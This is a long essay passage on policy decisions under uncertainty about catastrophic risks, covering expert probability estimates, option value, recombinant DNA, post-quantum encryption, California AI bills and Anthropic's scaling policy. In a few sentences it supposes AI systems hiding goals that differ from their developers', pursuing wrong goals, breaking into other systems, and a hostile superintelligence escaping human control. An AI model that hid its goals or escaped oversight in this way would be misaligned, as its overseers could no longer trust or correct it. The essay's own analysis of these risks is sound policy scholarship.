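The likelihood of a disaster was even more important in a study of terrorism insurance that Lempert and colleagues describe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so the US government promised to cover part of their losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most to whether the scheme would save taxpayers money. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, relative to a commercial firm's estimate. The other was how much a future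 Congress would pay uninsured owners. Two government bodies had concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that uninsured owners would get nothing. RAND found that it would save money under a wide range of assumptions, and Congress renewed it. Members of Congress needed to know whether the firm's estimate was roughly right, but they did not need an exact probability.

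### Belief and plausibility

People may disagree about a probability partly because they use one number to express several things. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a Georgetown University policy paper, Lohn (2026) recommends using two more numbers alongside "P(doom)", which is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The first is belief, the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen. The second is plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

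He explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, because two are blank, so the plausibility is 4/6. If somebody insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know about the die.

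Lohn describes an expert's opinion in the same way, with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

Now imagine two experts who both say that the probability of extinction by AI is 25%. Lohn takes this figure from a group of worried forecasters in an earlier study, and shows that it could stand for either of these opinions:

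| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and considers the outcome partly random, like the roll of a familiar die. The second knows almost nothing, and she got her 25% by comparing two very small pieces of evidence. An official who hears only "25%" can't tell which expert gave it.

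The same method may show where two people disagree. In the study Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, 250 times lower than the worried group's estimate. In principle, both groups could have a belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then think there was strong evidence against extinction, while the worried group would think that hardly anybody knew anything. Lohn does not claim this was so. Their beliefs probably differed too, because the worried group gave weight to more intelligent species having driven others to extinction, and the sceptics to how slowly the world usually changes. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

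The two extra numbers help less with deciding what to do. With the first expert's 25%, a government should buy every measure in the earlier example, even the $100 billion one. If it treats the second expert's belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on p, the $1 billion measure only just breaks even at 0.1%, and the $100 billion measure is worth far more than it costs at 99.7%. Her evidence is therefore consistent with every decision in the table, and the government still has to decide how to act on it. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined experts who disagree.

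Her 25% is also very fragile. If she moved two thousandths of her certainty from "it won't happen" to "it will", Lohn's formula would give 75%. If an analyst split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the probability would be about 50%.

Complete ignorance does not determine a particular probability, because an even split can give different answers depending on how the analyst divides up the question. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards all fail, and nobody knows anything about any of them. An even split gives each safeguard a 1 in 2 chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is then 1 in 16 if the failures are independent, but 1 in 2 if the safeguards always fail together. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) comments on a model of AI risk with several such layers and argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give a higher probability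 of doom than it first seems, because of how the layers are related.

Combining experts' opinions makes the choice of method even more important. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because each expert has some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4%. Another gives 3%, with a plausibility of 32%, because it treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance.

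Lohn calls these "strange and varied outcomes" an important shortcoming. He also admits that experts have had less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probability, and that all three are attempts to quantify something nobody can know. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. This takes almost no extra effort and would have distinguished the two experts immediately.

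The word "plausibility" can mislead, though. A plausibility of 99.7% here means only that the expert knows of almost no evidence against the catastrophe, not that the catastrophe is likely. An invented disaster would have a plausibility of 100% until someone found a reason why it couldn't happen. Lohn expects that high figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. If they acted on plausibility alone, they would be relying on a mere possibility argument, even though it is expressed as a number.

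### Measures that add to the danger

So far, the only drawback of a bad measure considered here has been its cost. A defender of the conditional premise can reply that a measure may also make the disaster more likely, and that nobody can know whether it does without evaluating the risk.

Suppose the measure removes a share e of the original probability, as before, but has a side effect that adds δ to it. The measure then saves (ep − δ)L on average, and the decision threshold becomes:

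p > c/(eL) + δ/e

At p = 0.38%, the $1 billion measure lowers the probability by 0.038 percentage points. If the side effect raises it by 0.03 points, the net reduction is only 0.008 points, which is worth $800 million, less than the measure costs. The break-even value of p rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the side effect were 0.04 points, the measure would increase the danger and would be a mistake even if it were free. At p = 3%, the measure would still be well worth buying with either side effect. A tiny side effect therefore makes a decision that was easy without it depend on the disputed estimate of p.

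A side effect of 0.03 percentage points is three chances in 10,000, and nobody could measure an effect that small on an event that has never happened. As the loss L grows, the price matters less, but the second term, δ/e, stays at 0.3%. High stakes can therefore justify an expensive measure, but not one that may do more harm than good, because they increase the harm as well as the good.

Safety measures sometimes backfire. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to how professionals study disasters, explains that adding a safety device makes a system more complicated and so gives it new ways to fail. The device can also make workers complacent or encourage managers to run the system faster. Cooke draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another quickly and in many ways. Other researchers find Perrow too fatalistic,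 and critics call his theory vague and hard to test.

A warning about a technology could also speed up its development. Cooke quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". Altman gave this as his opinion, and he runs one of the companies Yudkowsky warned about, so it isn't good evidence that the warnings backfired. But they could have, because anyone who says that a machine might become powerful enough to take over the world is also telling investors how powerful it might be.

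This is a serious defence of the conditional premise, and it supports a claim close to that premise. Before adopting a measure, a government needs some reason to think that the measure won't add more danger than it removes. But knowing how the measure works can provide that reason, even without a good estimate of the side effect. For example, a sprinkler may leak and ruin an office, but nobody can describe how it would burn down the city. Measures that depend on people's reactions are much harder to judge. If one country pauses its AI research, rival countries might pause too or see a chance to get ahead.

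A government may therefore do better with measures that protect people from the effects of a disaster. Cooke complains that people who study global catastrophes concentrate on hazards, such as an asteroid or an engineered disease, and neglect the vulnerabilities that allow a hazard to kill many people. An island refuge could protect its inhabitants from several hazards, so the government would not have to estimate the risk of each one separately. Suppose a $10 billion refuge removed 10% of the risk of extinction from every cause. With the same $10 trillion loss, the refuge would be worth its cost if the total risk of extinction were at least 1%. The tournament's median estimates of that risk were 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts, so the refuge would break even on the first estimate and be worth six times its cost on the second.

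No refuge would protect against every catastrophe. A hostile superintelligence, for example, could presumably find one on an island. Leaders with a safe place to go might also take more risks. It's hard to say how much that would add to the danger, but a government can at least weigh this specific risk against the lives the refuge might save.

### Clueless about both options

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined a more general version of this problem, which she called "cluelessness". Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may eventually change who meets whom and which children they have. One of those children could become a tyrant, but not helping could just as easily lead to the birth of a tyrant. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks people can ignore it, because they have no reason to think either possibility more likely. Hansson's symmetry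 tests exclude such worries in much the same way.

Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when people have specific reasons to expect a choice to do good in the long run and others to expect it to do harm, but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether this would be good.

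Many measures against future technologies seem to be of this second kind. Research on controlling AI may prevent a disaster, but it may also make powerful systems easier to sell and so speed up their arrival. Suppose an official can say only that the side effect of the $1 billion measure could change the probability by up to 0.03 percentage points in either direction. At p = 0.38%, the measure is then worth between $800 million and $6.8 billion. This range includes values both above and below the $1 billion price, so if she has no good reason to prefer one value to another, she can't use the calculation to decide whether to adopt the measure.

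But complex cluelessness doesn't give the official a reason to refuse the measure either. If she doesn't know whether buying it would do more good than harm, she doesn't know whether refusing would be better. Complex cluelessness is therefore at most a reason to think that nobody can sensibly either mitigate the risk or leave it alone. The argument for waiting needs a further reason, such as one for treating inaction as the default. The price is a weak reason to do so, because she would save $1 billion by refusing if she thought the good and bad effects balanced exactly. In this example they don't balance, because the measure also has an intended effect and even the worst side effect leaves it with some benefit.

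Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, who works on methods for assessing the risks of AI, replied in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If forecasts of extinction are unreliable, he did not see how anyone could confidently say that a restriction would make extinction more likely. But he also said it wasn't clear to him that governments should restrict AI.

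In terms of the formula, Narayanan and Kapoor were claiming that δ is greater than ep for these restrictions. To compare these two probabilities, they need some evidence about both. They could answer that people sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A doctor may know that a drug makes a certain illness worse without knowing how likely her patient is to have it. This answer is fair if their evidence is as good as the doctor's, but in 2024 they left the argument for a later essay. Their 2025 claim that some restrictions *might* make a catastrophe more likely is much less vulnerable to Englander's objection. Their view that the state should not restrict people on weak grounds is also much less vulnerable, because it doesn't depend on restrictions being dangerous.

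Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, is a strict one. If p is close to zero, a measure that only reduces the risk of catastrophe saves almost nothing, so even the $1 billion measure fails. A measure can pass only if it has other benefits. If these benefits are worth b, and there is no harmful side effect, the threshold is:

p > (c − b)/(eL)

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on making computer networks more secure and saves $1.2 billion by preventing ordinary crime. The threshold is then below zero, so the programme is worth its price whatever the probability of a catastrophe. This is a counterexample to the conditional premise, because the government can sensibly buy the programme without evaluating the risk of catastrophe.

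As Englander wanted, the security programme would probably also help if the risk is high, because better security should make it harder for a dangerous AI to break into other systems. But a government that bought only measures of this kind might do far too little. If p is really 3%, the government loses $20 billion on average each time it turns down a $10 billion measure like the one in the table.

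## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

A government that turns down a $10 billion measure this year can still fund it in ten years, when it may know much more about the danger. So someone who believes that early evaluation is possible can still recommend waiting, because a later evaluation would be better. Whether waiting is good advice depends on what would be lost by it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

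Economists have a standard argument for delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered wild land that somebody wants to develop. Development is permanent, and people will learn only later how much they value the land wild. Preserving it for now is worth more than comparing the expected benefits of the two choices suggests, because preservation leaves the option to develop later.

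Suppose a dam in a valley would earn 60. The untouched valley is equally likely to prove worth 100 or nothing, so it is worth 50 on average, less than the dam. But if waiting a few years would reveal the valley's worth and reduce the dam's earnings by only 5, the owner could keep the valley if it is worth 100 and otherwise build the dam and earn 55. That plan is worth 77.5 on average, compared with 60 for building at once.

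The OECD calls the value of information gained by such a delay "quasi-option value". It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

Both sides of a dispute about technology can use the argument for avoiding irreversible choices. Governments can lift a ban on mirror bacteria, but nobody could recall the bacteria once they had spread, so the argument favours the ban. But money spent on precautions may also be impossible to recover. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as an investment that owners can't easily convert to another use, and a safety system for a machine that never arrives would be just as hard to reuse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connects his work with Arrow to later research on when firms should put off an investment they can't reverse. In the economics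 of pollution, the risk of irreversible damage favours acting early, while the risk of spending money that can't be recovered favours waiting.

### When waiting loses

In this example, a danger has a 10% chance of being real. Acting now costs 1 and removes it. Waiting reveals whether it is real, but removing it then costs 5 because the technology has become entrenched, as in the Collingridge dilemma. Waiting therefore costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, half as much as acting now. It is the better choice even though late action is five times as expensive, because there is only a 10% chance that late action will be needed.

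Now suppose that late action fails 20% of the time, and that a failure costs 100 in all, including the money wasted on the attempt. The average cost of waiting becomes:

0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 2.4

Acting now still costs 1, so waiting is the worse choice. If late action fails with probability f, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (5 + 95f), which equals 1 when f is 5/95, or about 5%. The next table gives this break-even failure rate for other probabilities of danger and a larger loss.

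| Chance that the danger is real | Break-even failure rate if failure costs 100 | Break-even failure rate if failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.95% |
| 3% | 30% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

With the smaller loss, people who disagree about how likely the danger is will often disagree about when to act. If the probability is 1%, waiting is better unless late action is certain to fail. With the larger loss, waiting makes sense only if one is about 99% sure that late action will work, even if the danger is unlikely. As with decision thresholds, a large enough loss would justify acting now against almost any possible danger.

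The example assumes that early action works, which is doubtful when nobody has seen the technology. If early action failed half the time and left no second chance, acting now would cost 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 6, and waiting would be better. But if people could try again once they knew the danger was real, acting now would cost 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2, still slightly less than waiting. So an unreliable early measure can be worth taking if it doesn't interfere with a later one.

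The example also assumes that people learn something by waiting. If they don't, they will face the same decision later knowing no more than they do now, and acting will cost five times as much.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and one planned experiment involved DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The group acknowledged that nobody had shown the danger to be real.

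About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in 1976. Further research and experience gave no sign of the feared harm, so the NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of the decade.

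This early action meant that some laboratories put off some experiments for about seven months, a sacrifice small enough to justify without estimating the probability of harm. The rules that followed lasted longer and were more burdensome. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the scare as an overreaction. He was right that the precautions turned out to be largely unnecessary, but the signatories couldn't have known that in 1974.

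The Asilomar case shows that scientists can take a precaution early and undo it when they learn more. It can't show that early action prevents catastrophes, since there was apparently none to prevent. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Few people knew the techniques, most of them relied on public grants, and the first big company in the field, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. The conference organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so they did not address the problem of people who want to cause harm.

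### Replacing encryption before the machine exists

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could solve these problems quickly if it were large and reliable enough. Nobody has built such a machine, but the theory behind this threat to encryption is unusually solid, and the main unknown is when one will be built.

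For some of the harm, late action is certain to fail. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them when the machine arrives, and no later improvement in encryption will protect the copies he already has. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until the machine exists. It is time to act if:

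x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects a machine that can break its current encryption in 15 years. It is already late, because the records it encrypts just before the switch must stay secret until 28 years from now. Even if it could replace everything tomorrow, a spy who copied a record today could read it during the last 5 of its 20 years. A shop that also needs 8 years to switch, but must protect its data for only 2, has 5 years to spare.

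Nobody knows z, so applying the rule still requires a forecast. But the forecast can be rough, because the hospital should start now if the machine will arrive at any time in the next 28 years. If its arrival by then is uncertain, the hospital has to weigh the chance of it against the cost of switching.

Governments started early. The US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose replacements in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in 2024. An agency that had waited for the machine before starting would have had nothing to switch to for about eight years. The official timetables mostly end in 2035:

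- In 2022 the US government set itself the goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. A NIST draft from 2024 would discourage the most common existing methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.
- The British plan, from 2025, tells organisations to find out what they need to replace by 2028, replace the most important systems by 2031, and finish by 2035.
- The European Union's plan, also from 2025, has member states start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030, and replace as much of the rest as feasible by the end of 2035.

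Some people close to the technology now think this is too slow. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, have set themselves a 2029 deadline. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda also now plans for 2029 instead of 2035. He thinks software should already warn users when a connection lacks the new protection, because hardly anyone can be sure that everything they send will stop being sensitive within three years. This applies Mosca's rule to a message sent today, with y at zero and z at three.

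Google and Cloudflare prioritize digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its stated source. Recording a signature today doesn't help a forger much, so x is close to zero. But anyone who could forge signatures could send malicious updates that devices would accept as genuine, so every device has to switch before the machine exists. The rule then becomes y > z, a serious constraint for equipment that owners keep for decades.

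Switching early has drawbacks too. Valsorda complains that everything in the new cryptography is "annoyingly large", and newer methods have had less testing. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method that NIST was still considering as a standard. Many systems therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This protects users against a flaw in the new method as well as against a future quantum computer.

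### A law for models not yet known to exist

People know how the machine would threaten encryption and have a replacement ready, but they disagree about the danger of AI itself, and the safeguards against it are much less certain. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training any AI model at a cost of more than $100 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill targeted catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

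Opponents objected to the bill because they considered the risks it addressed hypothetical. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who used to work at Google, told KQED that it regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) quotes a similar complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical threats to human existence and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as discrimination and faked sexual images.

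Her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, contains a better objection. The bill relied on guidance that NIST and the industry had not yet written, and developers had no standard tests for whether a model could cause the kind of harm the bill described. So even if the danger was real, the bill might not have worked. That the models did not exist is a weaker objection, since a rule for dangerous models imposes little burden until somebody builds one. But SB 1047 covered models based on their training cost rather than their danger, so it could have applied to a harmless model.

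Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help produce one. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* reports that Wiener called any suggestion that his bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd".

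Two weeks before the veto, the law professor Matthew Tokson defended the bill against Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate many existing laws. He also argues that people can divide the risk of extinction from AI into parts and estimate each one. For example, existing systems that pursue the wrong goals give some evidence about whether future ones will.

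Tokson recommends choosing the policy with the best worst outcome. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevents outweigh the harms, because someone who looks only at worst outcomes ignores how large or likely the benefits are. His case for SB 1047 is better if it relies on the bill imposing little burden. He calls its requirements basic and the bill "a small step", but its opponents disputed that the burden was small.

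### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in capabilities could then make mitigation impossible. The second edition (2026) adds that early measures may be harmful and that ineffective ones may become entrenched.

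This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but it puts more weight on the danger that a bad rule will also become hard to change. It leaves open which mistake is worse. The 2025 edition comes closest to an answer in its discussion of people losing control of AI. If that risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of technical work and preparation by governments. Waiting for clear evidence might then leave too little time, at least if progress is extremely fast and AI systems often hide goals that differ from their developers'. In the worked example, those two conditions would raise the failure rate of late action.

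Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. But it postpones work on risks that would need capabilities nobody can yet foresee, because mitigations are much easier to design once people know how a capability arises. The plan assumes that if safety research speeds up along with AI, researchers will foresee each postponed risk before it causes harm, although forecasters often get timing wrong.

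Governments can also use early rules to gather the missing evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think this should be the first aim of regulation, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help. They warn that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used such demands to delay action. Both dangers turned out to be real, and someone who started from recombinant DNA would worry more about unnecessary rules. But a duty to report accidents is useful in either case, because the reports may show there is little to worry about.

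California moved in this direction. The group Newsom had appointed published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which quotes the evidence dilemma and recommends policy that helps produce evidence. Later that year the state adopted SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections. They raised the revenue above which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Dropping the audits saved companies money but left the state more dependent on what the companies choose to look for.

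### Promising to act later

Some AI companies have promised to act once a model shows a certain capability. This looks like an ideal use of option value, because a company pays for expensive safeguards only if the danger comes closer. The company can also prepare them in advance, which makes late action less likely to fail.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy was meant for risks that did not exist when the company wrote it but might emerge quickly. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. The policy described the first levels of protection in detail and left the later ones largely undefined until the company knew more. Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.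 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy did lead to action. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky says the filters would not have become so robust without a policy like this one. He now works for Anthropic and led the policy's latest rewrite, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also says he doesn't know whether the filters were worth the effort.

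Recognising the trigger was harder than Anthropic had expected. It acted in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that wasn't enough to show they were dangerous. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. The worked example assumes that waiting reveals whether a danger is real, but here the technology changed faster than researchers could study it.

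Another trigger concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic once defined it partly as a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. In 2026 it replaced this with a model that could compress two years of progress into one, and it has revised that definition twice since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, AI that made research dramatically faster would not cross the threshold if other obstacles kept overall progress at its old pace.

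In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. The safeguards for later levels also looked unattainable. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get such protection within about two years except pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar.

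The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. They also report Anthropic's argument that the pledge discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

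Anthropic still commits to delaying when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Since April 2026 the policy has also allowed for pauses in other cases, and the July version says the company would "strongly consider" them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

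This was only a partial test of commitments to act later. Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors raced ahead, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the pledge. But a government that waits because companies have promised to act has to count a broken or withdrawn promise as one way late action can fail. If the safeguards in the worked example always worked, but there was a one in four chance that the company wouldn't use them, the expected loss from waiting would be about 2.9, nearly three times that from acting now.

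Karnofsky defends the change with, in effect, an argument from option value. AI changes so quickly that a company that commits early may commit to the wrong thing, while one that stays flexible can use what it learns. This is a good reason to revise a definition that turned out badly, but a less convincing reason to drop a promise to pause. People make binding promises when they expect to be tempted later, and a company in a race will be tempted to continue regardless of what it has learned.

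A law could apply the same trigger for a pause to every developer in a country, so no company would have to stop while its domestic rivals went ahead. Foreign rivals would remain a problem. Legislators could still amend the law, but they would also have to decide what happens when tests show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic faced that ambiguity in May 2025 and chose caution, which meant adding filters it could afford. Stopping development for years on equally ambiguous evidence would cost far more, and Karnofsky expects that if one company did it alone, most people would think it was crying wolf.
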